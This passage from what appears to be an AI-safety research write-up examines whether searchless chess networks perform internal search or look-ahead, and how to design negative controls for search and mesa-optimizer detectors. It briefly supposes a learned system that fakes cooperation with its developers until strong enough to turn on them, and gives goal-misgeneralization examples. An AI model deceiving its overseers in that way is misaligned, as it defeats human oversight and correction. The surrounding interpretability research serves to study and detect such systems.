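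On this account, current transformers already do some mesa-optimization and larger models do more, with no threshold at which it begins. The comparison with the grandmaster supports this less well than it seems to, because the post also says that a player with only one second is not optimizing at that moment, although earlier optimization shaped the decision, and Millidge could agree with that. The claim about degrees is better supported by the post's description of ordinary play. Strong players calculate a few moves, drop most alternatives on instinct, and skip over sequences they know by heart, a mixture that is hard to sort into search and non-search.

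A definition of search that includes small amounts of it must still exclude some systems. The post acknowledges that a transformer's attention layers, which scan many parts of the input and give some more weight, might technically count as search. It calls this unhelpful and proposes grading systems by their ability to make long-term plans with harmful consequences. Language models that reason step by step in writing are at the low end, models that plan with an external memory rank higher, and an AI that could simulate much of the world and choose among the outcomes would be at the top. A chess network would score very low on that scale, even if it searched, because it plans only for chess.

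The post makes predictions that experiments could refute. One involves the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A standard method, dynamic programming, builds the solution from solutions to smaller versions of the problem. The post predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems will not rediscover this method, and that networks trained on mazes or chess will not learn the repeated procedure a human programmer would write. It also predicts that a general language model will use different internal mechanisms for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could work for both.

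One commenter doubted the prediction about knapsack problems and expected a network with enough layers to learn dynamic programming. A defender of the post replied that such a finding would considerably change their view of learned optimization. Several papers suggest that transformers learn from examples in their input by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting parameters, but the defender thought the evidence inconclusive. A commenter answered with an experiment in which a twelve-layer transformer matched a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. The commenter took this as behavioural evidence that the transformer had learned something close to a general learning algorithm. So the view that learned search is messy could be wrong, even if the amount of search varies by degrees.

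If heuristics and search differ only in degree, a single label of "no search" is too crude for a control. Developers would need a series of networks that search by different amounts but play about equally well, and a good detector's score would rise with the amount of search. The seven programs in the small game are a small version of such a series. They play identically, so a detector that gave them all the same score would be measuring their play rather than their search.

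A single scale from heuristics to search may not be enough. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela's network sometimes compares several lines of play, but he expects any such search to be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. He also thinks it unlikely that the network represents its goal separately, so that one could replace the goal and have the same search pursue something else. The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires an explicitly represented objective as well as search, so a network could be a positive example for a search detector and a negative one for a detector of learned optimizers. Labels for controls should record at least how far ahead a network looks, whether it compares alternatives, how widely its mechanism applies, and whether it represents an objective.

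### Goals without search

Jenner also conceded, in reply to a reader, that an explicit objective might matter less for safety than he had assumed. If we could read an AI's planned actions from its activations, we might catch it preparing something harmful without finding where it stores its goal. Abram Demski, who writes about the theory of agents, had earlier questioned the definition more generally, arguing in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two different things.

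A selection process generates candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best it has found. A control process has only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course but can't fly several routes and pick the best. With a selection process, we can list the options and compare the chosen one with a random one. With a control process, we have to imagine what else it might have done, and often infer its goal too, because it doesn't have to represent one internally.

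Demski orders some examples from least to most agent-like. A bottle cap has no sensors and does one job. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat and achieves complex ends without any obvious representation of them. A guided missile may use a simple model of where its target is and calculate its course from formulae without searching. A chess engine has to play each game well, which makes it a controller, but it chooses moves by searching, which is a selection process. Only the chess engine clearly meets the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before that stage.

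He later used the term mesa-controller for learned systems of this broader kind. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* applies it to any effective strategy for steering towards an objective, including internal search, thermostat-like correction, and strategies that "have simply memorized a number of effective interventions". That phrase describes a distilled chess network rather well, even on p.b.'s account of what such networks contain. When the opponent's moves disrupt its progress, the network still chooses moves that tend to lead to won positions. A detector that flags such a network might then be correct, provided the flag means that the network steers competently towards an outcome.

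The behaviour that worries safety researchers doesn't obviously require search. Suppose a network learns rules for landing a spacecraft on a pad that was red in every training run. One rule is to fire the thruster that pushes the craft left when the red ground is on the left. If the craft is then placed above a landscape with a grey pad and a patch of red rock, the rules will land it on the rock. This is the same failure as the maze agent that went for red things instead of doors, but the network doesn't compare plans, so a detector that looked only for search would miss it.

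Behavioural accounts of goal-directedness are meant to cover such cases. Roughly, a system is goal-directed if it reaches a small set of outcomes from many starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance. We can test this without examining the system's internals, and researchers have turned related ideas into formal measures. On these accounts, Block's machine and a person might be equally goal-directed until the stored conversations run out.

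Richard Ngo, another writer on AI safety, objected that Demski's definition includes any highly competent policy. If so, a detector of mesa-controllers would flag every strong system and be no more useful than a measure of competence. Demski responded by adding a requirement that the system not be totally myopic. A question-answering system whose objective covers only the current answer doesn't steer the world, however good its answers are. He admitted he was not sure how to define myopia.

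It is unclear whether a distilled chess network meets the revised definition. Its training treats every position as a separate exercise, so one could call it myopic. But the engine's score for a position depends on what happens later in the game, and a network that plays by these scores steers the whole game towards a win. Until someone makes the requirement precise, Demski's approach gives good reason to doubt that an alarm on this network is a false positive, but not enough to call it a true positive.

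Search may still matter for what a system does in new situations. If gravity doubled in the landing example, the learned rules would probably fire the thrusters too late. A system that predicted the results of several plans and compared them could find a new way to land, if its predictions accounted for the change. Millidge similarly argues that direct optimizers can solve problems unlike anything in their training data. A controller made of separate rules seems more likely to fail, with some rules still working and others not.

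Demski expects a different kind of harm from a learned system without internal search. Such a system might become severely misaligned, he writes, but it would not explicitly plan to cooperate with its developers until it was strong enough to turn on them. He adds that nobody understands learned optimizers well enough to be confident about this. The advantage of search in new situations also has limits. A planner relies on its model of the world, and a model learned from familiar situations may be wrong in new ones. Search would then find the plan that is best according to the wrong model.

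There are reasons to detect search and separate reasons to detect competent pursuit of goals, and the two kinds of detector need different controls. A distilled chess network could be a negative control for a search detector if it doesn't search. For a detector of goal pursuit, the control would need to be a network that has learned a lot about chess but doesn't steer the game, such as one that identifies the opening from a middlegame position.

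### Where the views part

How these views bear on actual networks depends partly on how closely the networks' play matches the engine's. If p.b. and Millidge are right, the match should be worst in unusual positions and those with long winning lines, where the engine can calculate but the network has only its stored knowledge. Jenner's spectrum also allows for a worse match in these positions, but how much worse would depend on how widely the network's mechanisms apply. A close match matters less for Demski's view, because a network that wins by moves the engine would never play still steers towards a win.

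Evidence of look-ahead inside a network would count against p.b.'s description of that network. It would put the network on the search side of the distinction between patterns and search, but the distinction would still stand. Look-ahead along a single line of moves, without comparing alternatives, is harder to place. It is more than pattern recognition as p.b. describes it and less than search as Jenner uses the word, so neither label fits it well in a control that has only those two.

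What a detector responds to matters as much as what the network does. If a detector raises an alarm because the network accurately estimates who is winning, the alarm is useless to someone looking for search, but it may be a reasonable first sign for someone concerned with competent steering. Developers can avoid some confusion by stating before the test whether an alarm is supposed to indicate look-ahead, comparison of alternatives, an explicit objective, or pursuit of a goal.

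The hardest requirement is to show that search is absent. Good play from stored patterns doesn't show this, since a network could combine many patterns with occasional look-ahead. p.b. thinks a clear proof would require either much better tools for interpreting networks or control over the training data across several training runs. If search comes in degrees, developers may only be able to set an upper limit on how much of it a trained network does, unless they build the control so that it cannot compare future positions. Even a control that does no search would not be a negative for Demski's purposes if it still steered towards a goal.

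## How closely searchless chess networks match engines that search

The best-known attempt to train a network to reproduce an engine's play is the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. It solves almost as many chess puzzles as AlphaZero does with tree search. But it scores well below half the points in games against engines that search, and its choice of best move differs from Stockfish's in roughly three positions out of ten.

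### Learning from 15 billion engine scores

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million Lichess games, mostly between humans, and removed duplicate positions, which left about 530 million. Stockfish 16 then scored every legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would take a single copy of Stockfish roughly 8,680 days to compute.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted these to a chance of winning. For a score of c centipawns,

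win percentage = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·c))

A lead of one pawn corresponds to a win percentage of 59%, and a lead of three pawns to 75%. The network was trained to predict which of 128 equal bins between 0 and 100% contains the win percentage. It gives each bin a probability, and its estimate is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities.

The three versions of the network learn from different labels and choose moves by different rules. With s for the position, a for a move, s′ for the position after that move, z for the value of a bin and E for the weighted average, the rules are

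action values: argmax_a E[z | s, a]

state values: argmin_a E[z | s′]

behavioural cloning: argmax_a P(a | s)

The state-value rule picks the move that leads to the position with the smallest value, because that value is for the opponent, who moves next. The behavioural cloning version learns only which move Stockfish ranked first. The main network uses action values and has 270 million parameters in 16 layers.

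A network might carry out one step of a calculation in each layer, so more layers would let it calculate further. Ruoss and colleagues therefore trained small networks with different depths but equal numbers of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helps up to a point, although the odd result at 4 layers suggests that some of the variation comes from chance in training. The levelling off after 8 layers could mean that further steps of calculation are useless, or that the deeper networks lose as much by being narrower as they gain from the extra layers.

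Giving the teacher more time per move presumably made its scores more accurate, but it made little difference to how many puzzles small networks trained on those scores could solve. The networks solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of the puzzles when the teacher had 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds per move, respectively.

### A match on puzzles but not in games

In blitz, a fast form of chess, the large network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost positions that the network might fail to win, and that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. Ratings in the two pools of players may also be poorly aligned. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, noting that online ratings are well above ratings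 from in-person play and that nobody has evaluated these networks at classical time controls.

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament to compare the network with engines. They set the rating scale by assigning the large network 2299, its rating against programs on Lichess, so only the differences between ratings are informative. The table's figures come from the revised version of their paper, except for Stockfish's puzzle score, which comes from the first. The expected scores follow from the Elo formula.

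| Player | Explicit search | Rating | Expected score of the network against it | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | – | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | yes | 2470 | 0.27 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 0.09 | 99.1% |

The network's puzzle accuracy is 0.2 percentage points below AlphaZero's, but its expected score in 100 games against AlphaZero is only 27 points. Its expected score against its teacher, which is rated 412 points higher, is about 9 points in 100 games.

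In a puzzle, the solver has to find a strong continuation, but a game consists of dozens of decisions, most of them in positions without one, and a single bad decision can lose it. If a player makes a losing blunder once in every 100 moves, about a third of its 40-move games will contain one, yet the weakness might hardly affect its puzzle score. Strong players who analysed the network's games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of the games it lost to other programs.

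AlphaZero was much stronger with search than without it. In the first version of the tournament, its policy network alone was rated 1620 and its value network alone 1853, while the complete program with 400 simulations was rated 2502. The transformer was rated 2299, much closer to the complete program than to either network alone.

### Equal strength and equal moves

Two players can have the same rating even if they rarely choose the same move, so similar ratings do not show that two players usually choose the same moves. Close agreement on moves is a stronger claim than a similar rating, because players who always agreed would score the same against everyone.

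In the first version of their paper, Ruoss and colleagues reported that their large network chose Stockfish's top move in 69.4% of test positions. If agreement on one move were independent of agreement on the next, the two would agree on ten moves in a row only about 3% of the time. A network with 9 million parameters agreed with Stockfish in 64.2% of positions, but its rating was 292 points lower than the large network's. Networks with modestly different agreement rates can therefore differ greatly in strength.

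They also compared how the network and Stockfish ranked all the legal moves, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The score is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The large network scored 0.30, which would mean, if there were no ties, that it put 65% of pairs of moves in the same order as Stockfish. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because many positions have several good moves and the order of the bad ones never affects play.

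In another disagreement, the network, playing Black, gave up a rook for a knight and rated its position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. On the next move, the network's estimate reversed and agreed with Stockfish's. A program that used the network's estimates to search one exchange further might have detected the problem before giving up the rook. The players who analysed the games also described a distinct style, with frequent sacrifices and a tendency to play moves that set the opponent difficult problems.

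For a negative control, similar strength matters more than identical moves, because strength is the confounder that might trigger a detector. But to claim that a network reproduces a planner's decisions, a developer needs to compare the two move by move, and the distilled network's moves match the planner's only some of the time.

### Help from outside the network

Like the state-value rule, the action-value rule relies on an outside loop that runs the network once for each legal move and compares the estimates. This is also a search one move deep, although the network receives the move itself instead of the position that follows. The network also relies on the loop to exclude illegal moves, because its training never included them and its estimates for them are arbitrary. When Ruoss and colleagues compared its estimates for all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, the highest-rated move was legal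 in 0.5% of test positions.

Behavioural cloning avoids the loop because it needs only one forward pass per move, and its top choice was legal in 99.5% of the same positions. But among small networks trained on a million games, the cloning version was rated 492 points below the action-value version, which gives it an expected score of about 0.06 per game against that version.

Much of that gap came from the amount of training data. A million games provide about 1.6 billion action values but only 55 million best moves. When the researchers gave every version 40 million examples, the gap fell to 252 points. They suspect that most of the remainder would disappear if the network learned from Stockfish's scores for all the moves, because a best-move label contains no information about how good the other moves were. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much strength the outside loop itself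 contributes.

The second kind of help came from Stockfish. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate, and Ruoss and colleagues converted every such report to a 100% chance of winning. The network's training therefore doesn't favor a quick mate over a slow one. In one game, the 9-million-parameter version chose a mate in five when a mate in three was available. Because the network has no memory of its previous moves, it might then switch to a different winning plan on every turn, and the chance of a mistake grows as the game gets longer.

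To prevent this, the bot checked whether its top five moves all had estimates above 99%. If they did, it used Stockfish to confirm this, and then played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The Lichess ratings therefore measure a network with occasional access to an engine that searches. Stockfish helped the bot finish games it was already winning, so its use probably reveals little about how the network reached those positions, but anyone who reuses the bot as a searchless control should remove the Stockfish step.

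### Stronger networks since 2024

Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged that networks from the Leela Chess Zero project played better without search than theirs did. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to those networks, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adapts its attention to the geometry of the position. They trained a version with 191 million parameters, Leela-CF, on games Leela had played against itself with search. Its policy learned how the search had divided its effort among the moves, which gives much more information than the best move alone.

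Monroe and colleagues tested each Leela network in two ways. In one, the network plays its policy's top move after a single forward pass. In the other, it estimates the value of the position after each legal move and compares the estimates. They included Ruoss and colleagues' network in the tournament and again fixed its rating at 2299.

| Network and rule | Rating | Puzzles solved | Arithmetic per move, in billions of operations |
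|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF, compares all moves | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela-CF, single pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, compares all moves | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network, compares all moves | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Older Leela network, single pass | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

The ratings have margins of error of 36 to 40 points, but Leela-CF in a single pass was probably still stronger than the distilled Stockfish network. It used less than a fiftieth of the arithmetic and had no loop outside the network to compare moves. A developer can therefore remove that loop and still have a strong player, although the loop added 92 points to Leela-CF's rating.

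No engine with search took part in this tournament. If its ratings carried over to Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, the stronger version of Leela-CF would be 245 points below Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move and would be expected to score about 0.20 points per game against it. This comparison is rough because the two tournaments had different entrants.

Monroe and colleagues did compare the networks inside the full Leela engine. With search, Leela-CF was 105 to 112 points stronger than the older network over 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Without search, it was 278 or 298 points stronger, depending on the rule. The scales may differ here too, but the figures suggest that search makes up for some of a weaker network's mistakes.

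All these networks learned to imitate a search, which is not quite what a searchless player needs. Search visits promising moves in order to check them, while a network that plays at once has to commit to one. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they may contain few of the positions that the network reaches through its own mistakes. Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct both problems by continuing to train the released Leela network in games against itself, without any tree search. Leaving aside a term for the value estimates, the training minimized

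−E[A(s,a) · log π(a|s)] + β · E[KL(π_base ‖ π)]

Here A is the network's estimate of its chances after the move minus its estimate before it. The first term makes moves with a positive A more likely. The second imposes a large penalty if the new policy π gives very little probability to moves that were likely under the original policy π_base, and β sets the strength of this penalty. Without such a penalty, self-play soon settled on a single opening line, which took up 99.9% of the probability.

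After 2,000 training steps, the best version was rated 16.6 points (±8.3) above the original and scored 52% against it in 1,000 games. Since this was the best of several versions, the true gain is probably smaller. The run was too short to show how much further training could help, but it gives no sign that moving beyond imitation will soon let searchless networks catch up with engines that search.

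The puzzle results changed mostly where the original network had nearly found the right move. In 71% of the positions where the original network chose a wrong move, the right move was its second choice, and two of the fine-tuned versions corrected 29% of these. Neither corrected any position where the original had given the right move a probability below 5%. The fine-tuning appears to have reordered moves that the network already ranked highly.

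A control in the same experiments gives reason for caution about matching networks by puzzle score. Miłosz and colleagues trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions, excluding the test puzzles. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% overall and from 60% to 68% on the hardest puzzles, by far the largest tactical gains in the study. But the retrained network's rating fell by 258 points, and in 1,000 games against the original it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

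Another version, whose training strongly encouraged varied moves, solved 83.1% of a puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games. A puzzle score is therefore a poor substitute for a rating. If a developer chose a searchless control because it solved as many puzzles as a planner, a detector could pass the test just by responding to the planner's greater strength in games.

### Where the play diverges

The views of Millidge and p.b. imply that searchless networks should do worst where winning lines are long. Forced mates test this fairly directly. Miłosz and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved only if the network kept the forced mate on every move. The original Leela network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five.

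The first move seems to become harder to find as the mate gets further away, as well as there being more moves to get wrong. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the rest is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds the first move in 58.0/77.2, or 75%, of cases. The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two.

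An engine that searches every line nine turns deep is certain to find a mate in five. The network is not guaranteed to find it, and its decline is consistent with relying on stored patterns, since longer patterns are rarer in the training data. But a network that looked ahead internally for only a few moves could show the same decline.

Some differences from an engine have causes other than the lack of search. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the distilled Stockfish network receives only the current position, so it can't detect repetitions. An outside program therefore sets a move's estimate to 50% if the move would complete a third repetition. The network still can't plan to avoid being forced into one. Much of this problem comes from the input rather than the lack of search, since Leela-CF receives the last seven positions as well as the current one, and markers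 for repetitions.

Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9-million-parameter network on unfamiliar positions using Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows before the game. The pieces move much as they do in standard chess, but memorized openings are of little use. The network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539, and the team concluded that the change was too great for their models to handle.

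Millidge and p.b. would expect a drop, and Jenner's view allows for one too, but the test covers only the smallest of the three main networks. Ruoss and colleagues also gave no rating for a searching engine in the same variant, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from different opponents and how much from the network's unfamiliarity with the positions. To show whether search protects against unusual starting positions, we would need to compare networks and engines that are equally strong at ordinary chess.

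### Trading training for search

Strong play without search predates chess transformers. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone, and *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports an Elo rating of 3,055 for its network without tree search and 5,185 for the complete program. Taken literally, the Elo formula gives the network about one win in 200,000 games against the complete program.

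Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. He trained AlphaZero-style players of many sizes on small versions of the board game Hex. For a given playing strength, a tenfold increase in training computation could reduce the search computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. This ratio may be different in chess.

In a smaller chess experiment, described in *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) trained networks to represent positions as points, placing those with similar winning chances close together. They averaged the points for positions where White had a forced mate, subtracted the average for positions where Black did, and used the resulting direction to score moves. This player used explicit search, because a program outside the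 network extended the three most promising lines one turn at a time.

With the same network, the program's rating rose from 2115 when it searched two turns ahead to 2318 at three turns, 2433 at four, 2538 at five and 2593 at six. These ratings come from games against Stockfish at restricted strengths, so they are not comparable with the others in this section. A network about a fifth of the size reached 2548 at six turns, slightly above the larger network's 2538 at five, so one extra turn of search raised the rating about as much as having five times the parameters.

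A claim that a searchless network plays as well as an engine is therefore incomplete without the engine's search limit. A network that matches an engine at 50 milliseconds per move will probably fall behind when the engine gets one second, because the extra time lets the engine search more but doesn't change the network's single forward pass.

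## Whether searchless chess networks look ahead internally

Jenner and colleagues found that in many hard puzzles, a forward pass of Leela's policy network contains information about the player's move after the opponent's reply, and the network's choice of current move depends on that information. Later studies found weaker evidence that longer lines and alternative moves are also represented. It is less clear whether any of this amounts to search.

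These studies count each player's move separately, so the player to move makes the first, third, fifth and seventh moves of a line. Their main example is the knight sacrifice that p.b. discussed, in which White gives up a knight on g6 and then checkmates with a rook on h4. Several different things could be true of a network that finds the knight move:

| Claim | What it means in this puzzle |
|---|---|
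| The network represents a future move | A researcher can read from its activations that the rook will go to h4 |
| The network uses a future move | The knight move becomes less likely if that information is destroyed |
| The network compares alternatives | It also works out where other first moves or other black replies lead, and the results decide the choice |
| The network runs a general procedure | The same computation works on lines unlike those in its training data |

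A network looks ahead if it represents a future move and uses that representation, and it searches if it also compares alternatives. How widely it does either is a separate question, because a network could follow a single line of play in any position, or compare several lines only in familiar positions.

### One puzzle inside the network

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares through all 15 layers. At the end, it scores a move using only the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves in a similar way. If so, the activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's checkmate while the network is still choosing White's first move.

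They tested this with activation patching, replacing the network's activations at one square and one layer at a time with those from an altered board. For the knight puzzle, the altered board differed at h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. The replacement did the most damage at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6, where the knight lands, in the late layers. The effect of the change on h6 therefore seems to reach the decision through h4.

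The altered boards had to be chosen carefully because if the change puts a black pawn where it can capture the knight, Leela can reject the sacrifice with a simple rule of thumb, and patching provides no evidence about look-ahead. The team generated a few hundred small changes per puzzle and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% while hardly affecting a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They then used the one that changed the weak network's choices least.

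They used the same weak network to select the puzzles. Starting from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they discarded any in which it gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

The researchers measured damage in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most damaging square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching those squares lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison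 is demanding because it uses the worst of about 61 squares in every puzzle.

The puzzle selection limits how far the average effect generalizes. The opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in puzzles without such a capture, and the study doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

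### From the future move to the present one

If information about the rook move is stored at h4, it must reach g6 to affect the knight move. Attention layers carry information between squares. Each layer of this network has 24 attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, and that weight sets how much information one square in the pair receives from the other.

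When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (the twelfth head in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together did much less damage.

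In most puzzles, however, the single weight mattered less than that, so L12H12 cannot be the only route. When the opponent's reply was not a capture on the first move's square, the weight mattered less than the other 4,095 weights combined.

The team also looked for signs that the network works out what a piece would do after a future move. They identified 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the knight puzzle, the rook heads could carry information from h4 along the lines that a rook there would control. In puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes that move and blocked the information leaving its landing square, except along the path to its starting square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or a random square, had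 little effect.

This is harder to explain by a pattern that only marks h4 as important, because which heads are involved depends on the piece that will arrive there. It doesn't rule out stored patterns, though, because rook heads presumably also serve simpler purposes, and a pattern several moves long could specify the piece as well as the square.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to name the landing square of the third move. It takes the landing square of the first move, t₁, which they can read from the network's output, and gives every square y a probability

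Pr(y | t₁) = softmax_y( h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c )

where h_y stands for the activations on square y, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The form copies the way an attention head computes its weights. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters.

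The gap between the trained and random networks shows that training put the information there, but a trained network that recognizes pieces and threats but misses the tactic would be a more informative comparison than a random one. The evidence that the network uses the information comes from patching and from cutting attention weights, not from the probe.

### A test on composed problems

p.b. thought that stored patterns could explain all these results and looked for a test that might tell the difference. The test adapts p.b.'s thought experiment about two outputs to Leela's move and its expected result. If the network finds a forced mate by following the line to the end, it should also estimate that White is almost certain to win, whereas a move chosen by pattern could come with a low estimate.

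For the test, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of a German chess composition association. Composed problems are unlike positions from real games, so patterns learned from games should help less in solving them. After removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 problems in which White moves and wins. Only 1,895 of these had a single winning move, and 1,274 of those 1,895 were mates in fewer than ten White moves.

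The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It did better on the deeper mates than on the shallow ones, the reverse of what p.b. would expect from a player who calculates. Its estimated chance of a White win averaged about 40% in the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and about 30% in those it didn't. The average estimate dropped to zero in solved problems where White was far behind in material, although White had a forced win in all of them.

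The result on depth is weak evidence because, as p.b. suggested, people who compose short mates have fewer moves in which to surprise the solver, so they put the surprise into the first move. On mates from Lichess, the trend goes the other way, as the previous section showed. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found the same in BT4, a newer Leela network, whose accuracy without search fell from 99.6% on mates in one to 70.7% on mates in five. Stored patterns could explain such a decline as well as limited look-ahead could.

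The low winning estimates are harder to reconcile with the view that the network looks ahead. Jenner answered that the problems were probably too hard. He argued that the network often chose the right first move because it looked natural, without having found why it won, so its estimate would not be expected to rise. His team had used the weak network to remove puzzles of that kind, which made a correct answer better evidence that Leela had found the tactic.

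p.b. had considered a filter like this but expected the opposite complaint, that it would pick out the problems that transformers are bad at and then show that a bigger transformer is bad at them too. Both choices tilt the result. Jenner's team kept puzzles that Leela solved and a weak network did not, where look-ahead is most likely to appear. p.b. used problems far from the network's training, where any look-ahead specialized for ordinary games is most likely to fail.

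Jenner and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on p.b.'s question. They repeated their interventions but measured the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the right move. The results were similar, and disabling L12H12 lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49 on average. So in those puzzles, the component that carries information about a future move also affects the network's estimate of who will win. p.b. expected a network that had found the mate to be nearly certain of winning, and this experiment doesn't show that.

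p.b. conceded that the results were also consistent with a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps, but thought they ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. Jenner did not accept this from such a specific set of problems. He did find it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected that most of its parameters store knowledge and patterns. So the two of them disagree less about the network than about how to describe it.

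### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, so the seventh is the fourth by the player who moves first. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, because the earlier study had found that captures made a difference.

Patching the fifth move's landing square lowered the odds of the right first move in most groups of puzzles, though the size of the effect varied widely. The effect was strong when the player sacrifices two pieces in a row on different squares and then moves to a third square. Patching had little effect when the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Perhaps an obvious recapture needs no separate representation, but we can't tell from this experiment.

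A probe could find the seventh move's landing square only slightly more often than a probe on a random network could, and patching that square had a small effect. Cruz thinks this is about the limit of the network's look-ahead. Saying that Leela looks seven moves ahead would therefore be misleading without adding that the signal for the seventh is faint.

L12H12 carries information from the fifth move's square as well as the third's, and in some groups from the seventh's. It responds when the opponent captures on a square and the player's next move lands elsewhere, whether this happens at the start of the line or two moves later. This reuse is stronger evidence than the length of the lines, because a network with separate patterns for each length would not need to reuse a component like this.

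The reuse has limits. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, in lines that do not. In three-move puzzles where the opponent's reply does not capture on the first move's square, hardly any single head had a strong effect. One group of five-move puzzles did not fit Cruz's account of L12H12. Cruz writes that the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

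### Two candidate moves

Jenner and colleagues tested one line at a time, so they could not show that the network compares lines. Cruz looked for comparison in puzzles where the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The moves that followed had to be clear in both lines, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded mates. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met the conditions, and the groups Cruz analysed had 36 to 111 puzzles each.

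In Cruz's experiment, two lines of play begin with moves A and B. Patching the landing square of the third move in B's line often raised the odds of playing A, and patching the corresponding square in A's line often raised the odds of playing B. Information about both futures therefore affects the choice. This is consistent with the network weighing one line against the other, but doesn't establish that it does.

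But the way a policy network turns scores into probabilities would produce this pattern anyway. If A and B have scores a and b and no other move matters, then

log( p_A / (1 − p_A) ) = a − b

Lowering b, the score of move B, by 1 raises the log odds of move A by 1, even though A's own score is unchanged. Two components could each score one move independently, and damage that lowered one move's score would still make the other move more likely.

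The network scores two moves partly by their consequences and prefers the higher score, which one could already call a small search. Whether it is one depends on how the network computes the scores. The final comparison isn't evidence of search, because every policy network compares scores at its output, even one that stores a fixed number for each pattern. We would need to know that the scores come from working out and evaluating where each move leads. Cruz's result makes this more plausible, since each move's score depends on a later move in its own line, but the samples are too small to establish it.

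Lin and colleagues examined candidate moves in BT4 by a different method. They trained replacements for the network's attention and feed-forward layers that, much like the sparse autoencoders described earlier, divide each layer's work among many features. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as the squares a bishop controls. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, the researchers removed features one by one and listed the 100 whose removal changed that move's probability most. They measured the overlap between the two lists as

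overlap = features on both lists / features on at least one list

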